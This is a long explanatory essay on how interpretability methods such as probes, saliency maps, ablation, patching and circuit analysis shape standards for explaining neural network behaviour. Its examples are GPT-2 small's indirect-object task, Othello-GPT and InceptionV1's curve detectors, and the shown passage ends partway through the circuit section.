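# How interpretability methods shape standards of explanation for neural network behaviour

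## What does it mean to explain what a neural network does?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training rather than from written rules. Programmers choose a general layout and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right on example data. The finished network often works well without anyone knowing how, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out.

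Researchers try to explain what a neural network does in several ways. Some train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a chosen property from the numbers inside a network. Some search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that carry out one behaviour. Others try to sort the internal numbers into features, the properties that the network supposedly represents. Each method comes with a test of success, and a community that adopts the method tends to make the test part of its standard of explanation. That standard is what the community requires before it accepts an explanation of some behaviour. Older sciences have changed their standards too. Judging whether interpretability's changes amount to progress is harder than it looks, and requires some vocabulary for both networks and explanation.

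### Inside a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, which goes on to the next layer. In the simplest kind of layer, each number in the new list comes from one neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, often replacing it with zero if it is negative. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the layers produce for a given input are called activations, and they vary with the input.

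If a layer had only two neurons, one could plot its activations as a point on a sheet of paper. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so their activations form a point in a space with that many dimensions, called activation space. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of the first to minus one part of the second, and a weighted sum of the activations measures how far a point lies along it. Directions matter because single neurons have proved awkward to work with. Early research on image classifiers suggested that one neuron might encode *red* and another *vertical edge*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now suspect networks spread such features across many neurons, as directions in activation space.

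GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a good running example because it is small and researchers have studied it heavily. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another.

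GPT-2 small continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested the model on 100,000 sentences of this form, generated from 15 templates. It scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and in a sentence with exactly that gap, the right name would be about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was 49%, so roughly half of the probability went to words other than the two names.

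A child could finish the sentence, and would probably say that John wouldn't be giving a drink to himself. The model has only its arithmetic. So why "Mary"? The question could mean at least three things:

- Why this output? Somebody might want to know why the model put "Mary" above "John" in this one sentence.
- Why this kind of output? The model gets the name right with other names, places and objects, so there may be a general procedure to find.
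- How did training produce a model that does this? An answer would have to bring in the training text and the way the weights changed.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish local methods, which give information about a single output, from global methods, which give information about a whole model. They want a more demanding, "holistic" explanation that captures the full functional structure of the trained network. They also point out that the programmers already know the number of layers, the kind of neuron and the learning algorithm, because they chose them, but don't know the structure that training produced.

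### Intervening on a network

Researchers who study neural networks have advantages over biologists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three: they can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and change any number at any point in the computation. Changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output is an intervention, and most of the field's causal evidence comes from two kinds of intervention.

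Ablation removes a component's contribution, most crudely by setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output, so they replaced each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. These had the same grammar as the originals but three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Averaging over them keeps the information that a name occurs in a certain position but removes the information that one name occurs twice. If they had averaged over the original sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, the ablation would have preserved the repetition, which the task depends on.

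Patching replaces an activation with one from another run instead of removing it. Researchers run the model on the original sentence and on a version in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John". They then copy an activation, such as that of a single attention head, from the second run into the first. If the output shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that head carried information relevant to the difference between the two sentences.

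Findings of both kinds are conditional. From them, a researcher learns that replacing a given activation with a given value, on a given set of inputs, changed the output by a certain amount. Whether that explains the behaviour depends on what one thinks an explanation is, which philosophers of science had debated for decades before researchers began ablating attention heads.

### What philosophers have required

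The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern discussion from the deductive-nomological model, which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) set out in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. In this model, explaining something means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Hempel (1962) says in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* that prediction has the same structure.

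Deducing a fact from a law isn't enough to explain it, as the example of a flagpole shows. Suppose the pole has height h and the sun stands at angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length h / tan θ, and a ten-metre pole with the sun at 45 degrees casts a ten-metre shadow. That deduction does seem to explain the shadow's length. We can deduce the pole's height equally well from the shadow and the angle, using the same law, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall. It is that tall because someone at a factory made it that length.

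Neural networks raise a different difficulty for the same account. Given the weights of GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary and John, anyone can derive the output "Mary" by arithmetic. A defender could fairly say that one model's weights are not general laws. Still, the derivation is as rigorous as any in physics, and it leaves the person who asked "why?" no wiser. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain this using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and to what end, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how the algorithm is physically implemented. For a neural network, researchers know practically everything at the third level but lack descriptions at the first two.

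James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) ties explanation to what would have been different if something else had changed. Roughly, one variable helps to explain another if some intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. On this account, a flagpole's height helps to explain the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, because shortening the pole shortens the shadow, while shortening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged. The account fits interpretability unusually well because ablation and patching are interventions that researchers can carry out. But meeting Woodward's condition doesn't by itself show how a network works. A list of attention heads whose removal stops a model from correctly answering "Mary" identifies heads that make a difference, but doesn't explain what any of them does.

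A mechanistic explanation is meant to provide that story. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. Rabiza applies this idea to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). The investigator breaks the system into parts and sub-tasks, then works out which part performs which sub-task, and may put the pieces back together into a working model. Rabiza notes that the breakdown usually stops at components that researchers in a given discipline consider unproblematic. For the sentence about Mary and John, the entities could be attention heads and the activities could be operations such as copying a name from one position to another. Wang and colleagues proposed an account of this kind, a circuit of 26 heads.

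Working scientists seem to favour explanations that give causes and mechanisms. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) compared nine fields, from theoretical physics to psychology, and found causal explanation in nearly all of them, with mathematics the obvious exception. Explanation by deduction from laws came up only in theoretical physics. The pattern is clear, though the survey is a rough guide because it consists of short sketches by specialists.

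### Explanations that people can use

The accounts so far concern how an explanation relates to the thing explained, and leave out the person who is supposed to understand it. The philosopher Henk de Regt has built a theory of scientific understanding around that person. His central term is intelligibility, which he defines as the value that scientists attach to the cluster of qualities that make a theory easier to use. Intelligibility depends on people's skills as well as on the theory, so the same theory can be intelligible to some people and opaque to others with different skills.

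De Regt offers a test to show that intelligibility need not be subjective. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing exact calculations. De Regt and colleagues give the example of chemists, who can solve the equations of quantum mechanics for only the tiniest molecules. Chemists instead picture the regions where electrons are likely to be and see from how those regions overlap whether two molecules will react. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and other fields may need other tests because de Regt framed this one for quantitative theories. Neuroscience, for example, has many models and few grand theories, and the philosophers Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa have reworded the test to cover any scientific representation. Their version also suits a proposed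 explanation of a neural network.

Wang and colleagues state a procedure that would solve the problem of Mary and John: find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Anybody who has read it can tell, without doing any arithmetic, that the answer should change to "John" if Mary does the giving. The procedure therefore passes de Regt's test, but it would also pass if GPT-2 small did something quite different that happened to give the same answers. For de Regt, understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory and also fits the evidence and is internally consistent.

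### Three questions about one explanation

An explanation of a network's behaviour therefore has to answer three questions, and answering one well does not guarantee answering the others well.

1. Is it true of the model?
2. Is it enough?
3. Can a person use it?

A complete list of GPT-2 small's weights describes the model accurately but doesn't help anyone understand it. The explanation that the model drops the repeated name is easy to use, but we need experiments to find out whether it is true.

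Whether an explanation is enough depends on what somebody wanted to know. An account of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" may not explain why the model expects a name at all, when half of the probability goes to other words. Kästner and Crook describe a more striking case, in which researchers stuck a handwritten label with the word "phone" on an apple and the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of the picture would correctly mark the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighs the apple. When the researchers looked inside CLIP, they found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

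The gap between truth and usefulness embarrassed the field in the case of saliency maps. A saliency map is laid over an input image to highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to the network's decision. The simplest kind computes the gradient ∂S/∂x for each pixel x, which is the rate at which the score S for the chosen class would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps look grainy, and researchers have developed many refinements that look better. One of them, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, and tends to produce a crisp outline of the object.

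In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomised a trained image classifier, Inception v3, block by block from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with GradCAM, did not change however much of the network was randomised.

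A second test used networks trained on data with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and an analyst who saw only the picture could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, a popular refinement, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, became unrelated to the originals almost immediately.

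People remembered the comparison between saliency maps and edge detectors, which are old image-processing tools that find sharp boundaries in a picture. An edge detector uses no neural network or training data, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Viewers had been looking at outlines of birds, recognising that the bird was the important thing in the picture, and crediting the network with recognising it too.

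Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that part of this result came from the choice of images. If a picture contains one handwritten digit on a blank background, a good map for the trained network will highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too because there is nothing else there. The maps can then match without the method being at fault. They therefore built tasks in which the right answer was known in advance. In one, each image paired an object from one group of classes with an object from another, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network, but both objects with an untrained one. Plain gradients also highlighted both objects with the untrained network, and the two methods performed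 equally on these tasks.

This criticism of the verdict against guided backpropagation is fair, but it does less damage to the principle behind the test. Yona and Greenfeld themselves accept that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores the model. They worry that this condition, when applied carefully, is so weak that most methods will meet it. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the randomisation test on its own new image classifier as a routine check.

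### Plausible and faithful

Researchers already had names for the two sides of this gap, plausibility and faithfulness, but often conflated them. In a paper on natural language processing (NLP), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping them separate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They complain that many papers measure one and claim the other, which they think is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than no explanation.

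Jacovi and Goldberg advise against having people rate explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model without it. Users doing better at a task when given an explanation doesn't prove anything about faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false by design.

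Circuit research also uses "faithfulness" in a narrower, numerical sense. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because two procedures can produce all the same outputs without sharing any steps.

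Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will fail to match the model on some inputs. Researchers who look for counterexamples will therefore keep finding them, and can reject one method after another as unfaithful without learning much. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for some neighbourhoods of inputs but not others. They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much a given use requires.

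## If a network contains some information, does that explain its behaviour?

Probes are appealing partly because their accuracy at reading a property from a network's activations is easy to compute and compare. For several years, many researchers took high accuracy as evidence that the network represents the property, which made it easy to conclude that the network also uses it. Both inferences turned out to need more support than accuracy alone.

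### Training a probe

Suppose somebody suspects that GPT-2 small keeps track of which name occurs twice in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They could test this with a probe in four steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand such sentences and save the activations at one layer, at the last word.
2. Label each set of activations according to whether the first or the second name in the sentence comes up again.
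3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the model's own weights alone.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that played no part in its training.

The usual classifier is linear. For activations h, it computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities: p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b). Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by minimising −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) over the N training examples. Each row of A is a direction in activation space, so a linear probe that works also suggests which directions to examine for the property.

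This suggested a simple standard, that a network represents whatever a probe can decode from it. But researchers soon found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations of words than from trained ones, as Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field. Researchers had already found a similar problem with saliency maps, which could look the same for trained and randomised networks. Probes can succeed on random representations because a random list of numbers still distinguishes one word from another, and with enough examples the probe itself can learn which words are nouns.

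### When the probe does the work

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that could score well by memorising that "walk" is a verb. Its score would then reveal very little about whether the network had computed the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so that "walk" might be an adverb in every sentence. Because these labels follow no grammatical pattern, a probe can only learn them word by word. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

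They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real labels, but it could have got most of that accuracy by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

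Measuring selectivity could also change a conclusion about the network itself. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that the first layer's accuracy was slightly higher because probes could identify individual words more easily there.

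One drawback is that somebody has to choose the size of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted a measure that didn't depend so much on that choice. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. If the probe gives the right label a probability of one half, Alice spends one bit, and if it gives 1/1024 she spends ten. But Bob needs the probe too, so the full description length is

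L = (bits to describe the probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ).

A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary facts takes many bits to describe. In another version of the scheme, Alice sends the labels in batches, and she and the receiver both retrain the probe after each batch. Alice doesn't have to send the probe in this version, but if it needs a lot of data before it predicts well, she needs many bits to send the early batches.

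The two versions agreed closely. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones, a gap of only 5.6 points, but the description lengths were 85,000 and 470,000 bits. On the layer below, the probe did better on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real labels still had the shorter code. Voita and Titov therefore measure how much effort it takes to extract the labels, as well as how many of them the probe gets right.

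### Is there anything to find?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the search for simple probes. They argued that the natural measure of how much information a representation R carries about a property T is mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. A probe can only give a lower estimate of this quantity, and a better probe gives a closer estimate, so they argued that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. They also saw little wrong with memorising, since people learn words that way.

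Their argument has the awkward consequence that the activations of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. One can show this without training a probe. BERT computes its representations from a sentence S by a fixed procedure, which can't add information about S's grammar that S didn't contain, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). BERT also almost certainly gives different sentences different representations. If so, one could in principle recover the sentence from its representation, which means the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal.

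The proof is sound, but I think it mostly shows that the quantity of information wasn't quite what people wanted to measure. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but someone without the key can't read it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network might make information easier to extract and urge others to define this properly, which Voita and Titov's description length partly does. Ease of extraction is reasonable to care about because the later layers of a network can do only a limited amount of computation. They can pick up a property that lies along a single direction in one step, but this doesn't show that they do.

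### From present to used

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's final activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from those activations, then removed the directions the probe relied on. Other directions might still carry the property, so they repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. If BERT was using the property at that point, its predictions should get worse.

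Any damage to the activations might make predictions worse, so removing the same number of random directions served as a baseline. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Words predicted after removing the property (%) | Words predicted after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
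| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell where phrases start far better than guessing could, yet removing that information from BERT's activations did not reduce the model's prediction accuracy. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The largest drop came from removing grammatical relations, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. That removal took out 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and the model could also hardly predict anything after losing 738 random ones.

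Elazar and colleagues found no correlation across the six properties between probe accuracy and the damage from removal (p = 0.871). Six properties are far too few to rule out a correlation in general, but the phrase-boundary result alone is enough to show that a property can be easy to decode and make no difference to the output.

Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the task. In the test above, BERT could see the word it was predicting, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%, and removing information about where phrases start and where they end lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than random removal did. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only at one place in the network, so BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

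### The board inside Othello-GPT

These experiments and their models are now of historical interest. Researchers still use one case from the same period to test their methods, because the right answer is known exactly.

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. One player places black discs and the other white, in turn, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3", without the board or the rules. After training, the model chose an illegal next move only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained it on data that left out one of the four opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on the full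 range of games was still only 0.02%, so the model could not simply have memorised them.

To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the best linear probe on an untrained network, which was wrong about 27% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7% on the trained model, but their error stayed above 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model had a representation of the board, it was not a simple linear one.

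They then tested whether the model used this information. They took a position, chose one disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could reach it. This is much better evidence that the model used the information than the probe's accuracy, and it held up afterwards.

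In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. At one of the later layers, a linear probe for colours classified 74.8% of squares correctly and a nonlinear one 98.7%. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% correctly.

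Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product, but a probe with a hidden layer can. A linear probe can still tell whether a square is empty, and about 53% of squares are. A probe that always made this distinction correctly but guessed the colours at random would score about 76%, which is close to the linear probes' actual accuracy.

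The labels also suit the task, because Othello-GPT has to produce moves for both sides. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which arrives at the same relabelling, points out that the network alternates between the two players, which people usually don't do. Black and white, the obvious concepts for somebody looking at a board, were awkward for describing this network.

Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, and Nanda and colleagues say their own results don't contradict them. But the conclusion that Othello-GPT didn't encode the board linearly depended on how the investigators labelled the board, and the procedure gave no sign of this. When a probe fails, the information may be missing, the probe may be too simple, or the labels may not match the categories the network uses. Elazar and colleagues therefore seem too quick to say that a model can't be using information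 if a probe for it does no better than chance.

Relabelling is risky because anyone who tries enough labels will eventually find some that fit. In this case, Nanda and colleagues had other evidence. They found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even turns as the player to move changed. They could also flip a disc by adding one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, without step-by-step adjustment. The model then made an average of 0.10 errors in its set of legal moves for the altered board, compared with 0.12 using Li and colleagues' method and 2.72 with no intervention. The first two figures are practically the same, so intervening did not by itself show which description of the board was better. The simpler probe and the behaviour of the attention heads favour "mine" and "yours".

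Later work has mostly accepted that the model represents the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the claim to seven kinds of language model, using a method that doesn't rely on the original probes, and *MetaOthello* (2026) treats "mine", "yours" and "empty" as standard labels. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), OthelloGPT first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to find legal moves.

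I don't think the model's internal representation of the Othello board fully explains how it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes could read the whole board correctly with the layer at which the model had the right moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. Changing the board representation still changed the moves in those late positions, so the model had not stopped using it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also has simpler shortcuts for a nearly full board, where most empty squares are legal moves anyway.

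### What probe accuracy supports now

By 2025 the cautious view had become something like official advice. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and then testing those hypotheses by other means, such as intervention. They add that a probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined well enough to label. (They are more relaxed about probes that merely have to detect something reliably, where a correlation may be good enough.)

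Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box* that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, although it is older than the field of mechanistic interpretability. The strictest definition of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss requires a causal claim, so an ordinary probe wouldn't qualify.

Control tasks are still used, and the best ones have become more specific. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity much as Hewitt and Liang did, and takes a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong, because high selectivity rules out only the kind of shortcut that the control task imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes a better approach. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's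 written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes still outperform this control.

The most useful recent proposal is probably that of Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, who asks what a probe's score should be compared with. Garg sets a floor, which is the score that one could get from some simple description of the input without looking inside the network at all, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it covers:

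(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, the simple description records who placed each disc and ignores flipping. This correctly labels 80% of squares as black, white or empty. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe for black and white scores 74%, which is worse than the simple description, even though that description doesn't use the network. The probe therefore covers (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30 of the gap between 80% and 100%. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scores 99% and covers 92% of the gap.

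Garg also re-examined some well-known claims about language models, with mixed results. Probes that distinguish true statements from false ones looked unimpressive on sentences comparing the sizes of numbers, because the wording alone gave 97% to 99% accuracy. But when Garg tested probes trained on those sentences on Spanish–English translations, they still scored 97%, while a classifier using only the wording was at chance. That is hard to explain unless the probes had detected something more general than wording. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations scored 94% to 98%, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation scored 92% to 98%. The users were invented characters whose conversations were written to reveal these traits, so the scores can't settle whether the model represents them.

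A probe's score can also fall without the network getting worse at extracting information. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then gave them noisier studies. The probe's score (R², the share of variation it could predict) dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the available gap rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The noisier studies were less informative, and the networks extracted about the same share of what was available.

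These are one researcher's results in a preprint, and they depend on the choice of floor. A better description of the input could raise the floor and make a network appear to have achieved less. Garg also had to assume a perfect ceiling for the language models, except in Othello, where the ceiling is known. Still, an explicit floor lets researchers argue about what the probe has added, which an accuracy figure alone does not. Garg offers the method as a check to run before intervening, and does not claim that it tests whether a network uses what a probe can read.

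## What must a circuit do to count as an explanation?

A good probe score can show that a network contains some information. Circuit researchers want to know what the network does with it, and what each component contributes. Their approach began in research on image classifiers, with a very demanding standard of explanation.

### Rebuilding a curve detector

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that features, which correspond to directions in activation space, are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits people can study and understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative and admitted that their evidence for the last was anecdotal.

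Their main example came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Several neurons in one of its early layers seem to detect curves, each in a different orientation. This isn't straightforward to establish, because a neuron might instead respond to something that tends to accompany curves. For example, clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of these neurons.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four concern the images that make the neurons fire. When the researchers adjusted an image to excite a neuron as much as possible, a curve appeared. The photographs that excited it most contained curves in the expected orientation, and so did the artificial drawings. As they gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped firing and the next in the family started. The other three concern the weights. A method for detecting curves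 is visible in the weights leading into the neurons, later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output, and a person who understands the method can write the weights by hand.

The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* examined one of these neurons. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. Strong responses matched his labels well, but many images that excited the neuron had no curve he had noticed. Clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons had driven the response, found faint curves in many of the images without a labelled curve, and suggested that the neuron was better than a person at spotting them. They may be right, but the claim becomes harder to refute if any disagreement between the neuron and the labels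 is treated as a mistake in the labels.

Drawings gave cleaner evidence because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawn curves excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. Colour and brightness hardly mattered, but tiny changes in a curve's angle or radius could alter the response dramatically, which no one would expect from the description "detects curves".

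A curve detector takes its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. At each point along the curve, it has positive weights from simpler detectors whose orientation matches the curve there, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial neurons on this plan and found that they responded approximately as the trained ones did over a range of radii and orientations.

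By this standard, someone who has explained part of a network should be able to rewrite it and predict the effects of editing its weights. The match doesn't have to be perfect, and nobody specified how close it must be. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. They accept that such rigour limits them to claims about circuits, which are much narrower than claims about what a whole model does. Neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, make it harder to combine these small claims into larger ones.

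### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour, GPT-2 small's completion of the sentence about Mary and John. Their circuit is made of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, rather than features as in *Zoom In*. Features have meanings, but the researchers had to work out the heads' roles.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
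| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, collect this information and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
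| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do the name movers' job when those heads are missing |

Wang and colleagues found most of these heads with path patching, a form of patching that tests one connection at a time. Ordinary patching changes a head's output and lets all the later components respond, so it mixes the head's direct effects with effects that pass through other heads. Path patching keeps them apart in four steps:

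1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
2. Run the original again, holding every head at its original output except the one under test, which gets its output from the other version.
3. Record what the receiving component computes in this run.
4. Run the original once more, give the receiving component the recorded value, and see how far the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" changes.

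Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads directly raised "Mary" above "John", and two did the opposite. The first three attended mainly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whichever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. To find out why these heads attend to "Mary", the researchers used path patching into the part of them that determines where they attend. This led to the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here John). The same procedure led from these to the duplicate token and induction heads, and from the induction heads to the previous token heads.

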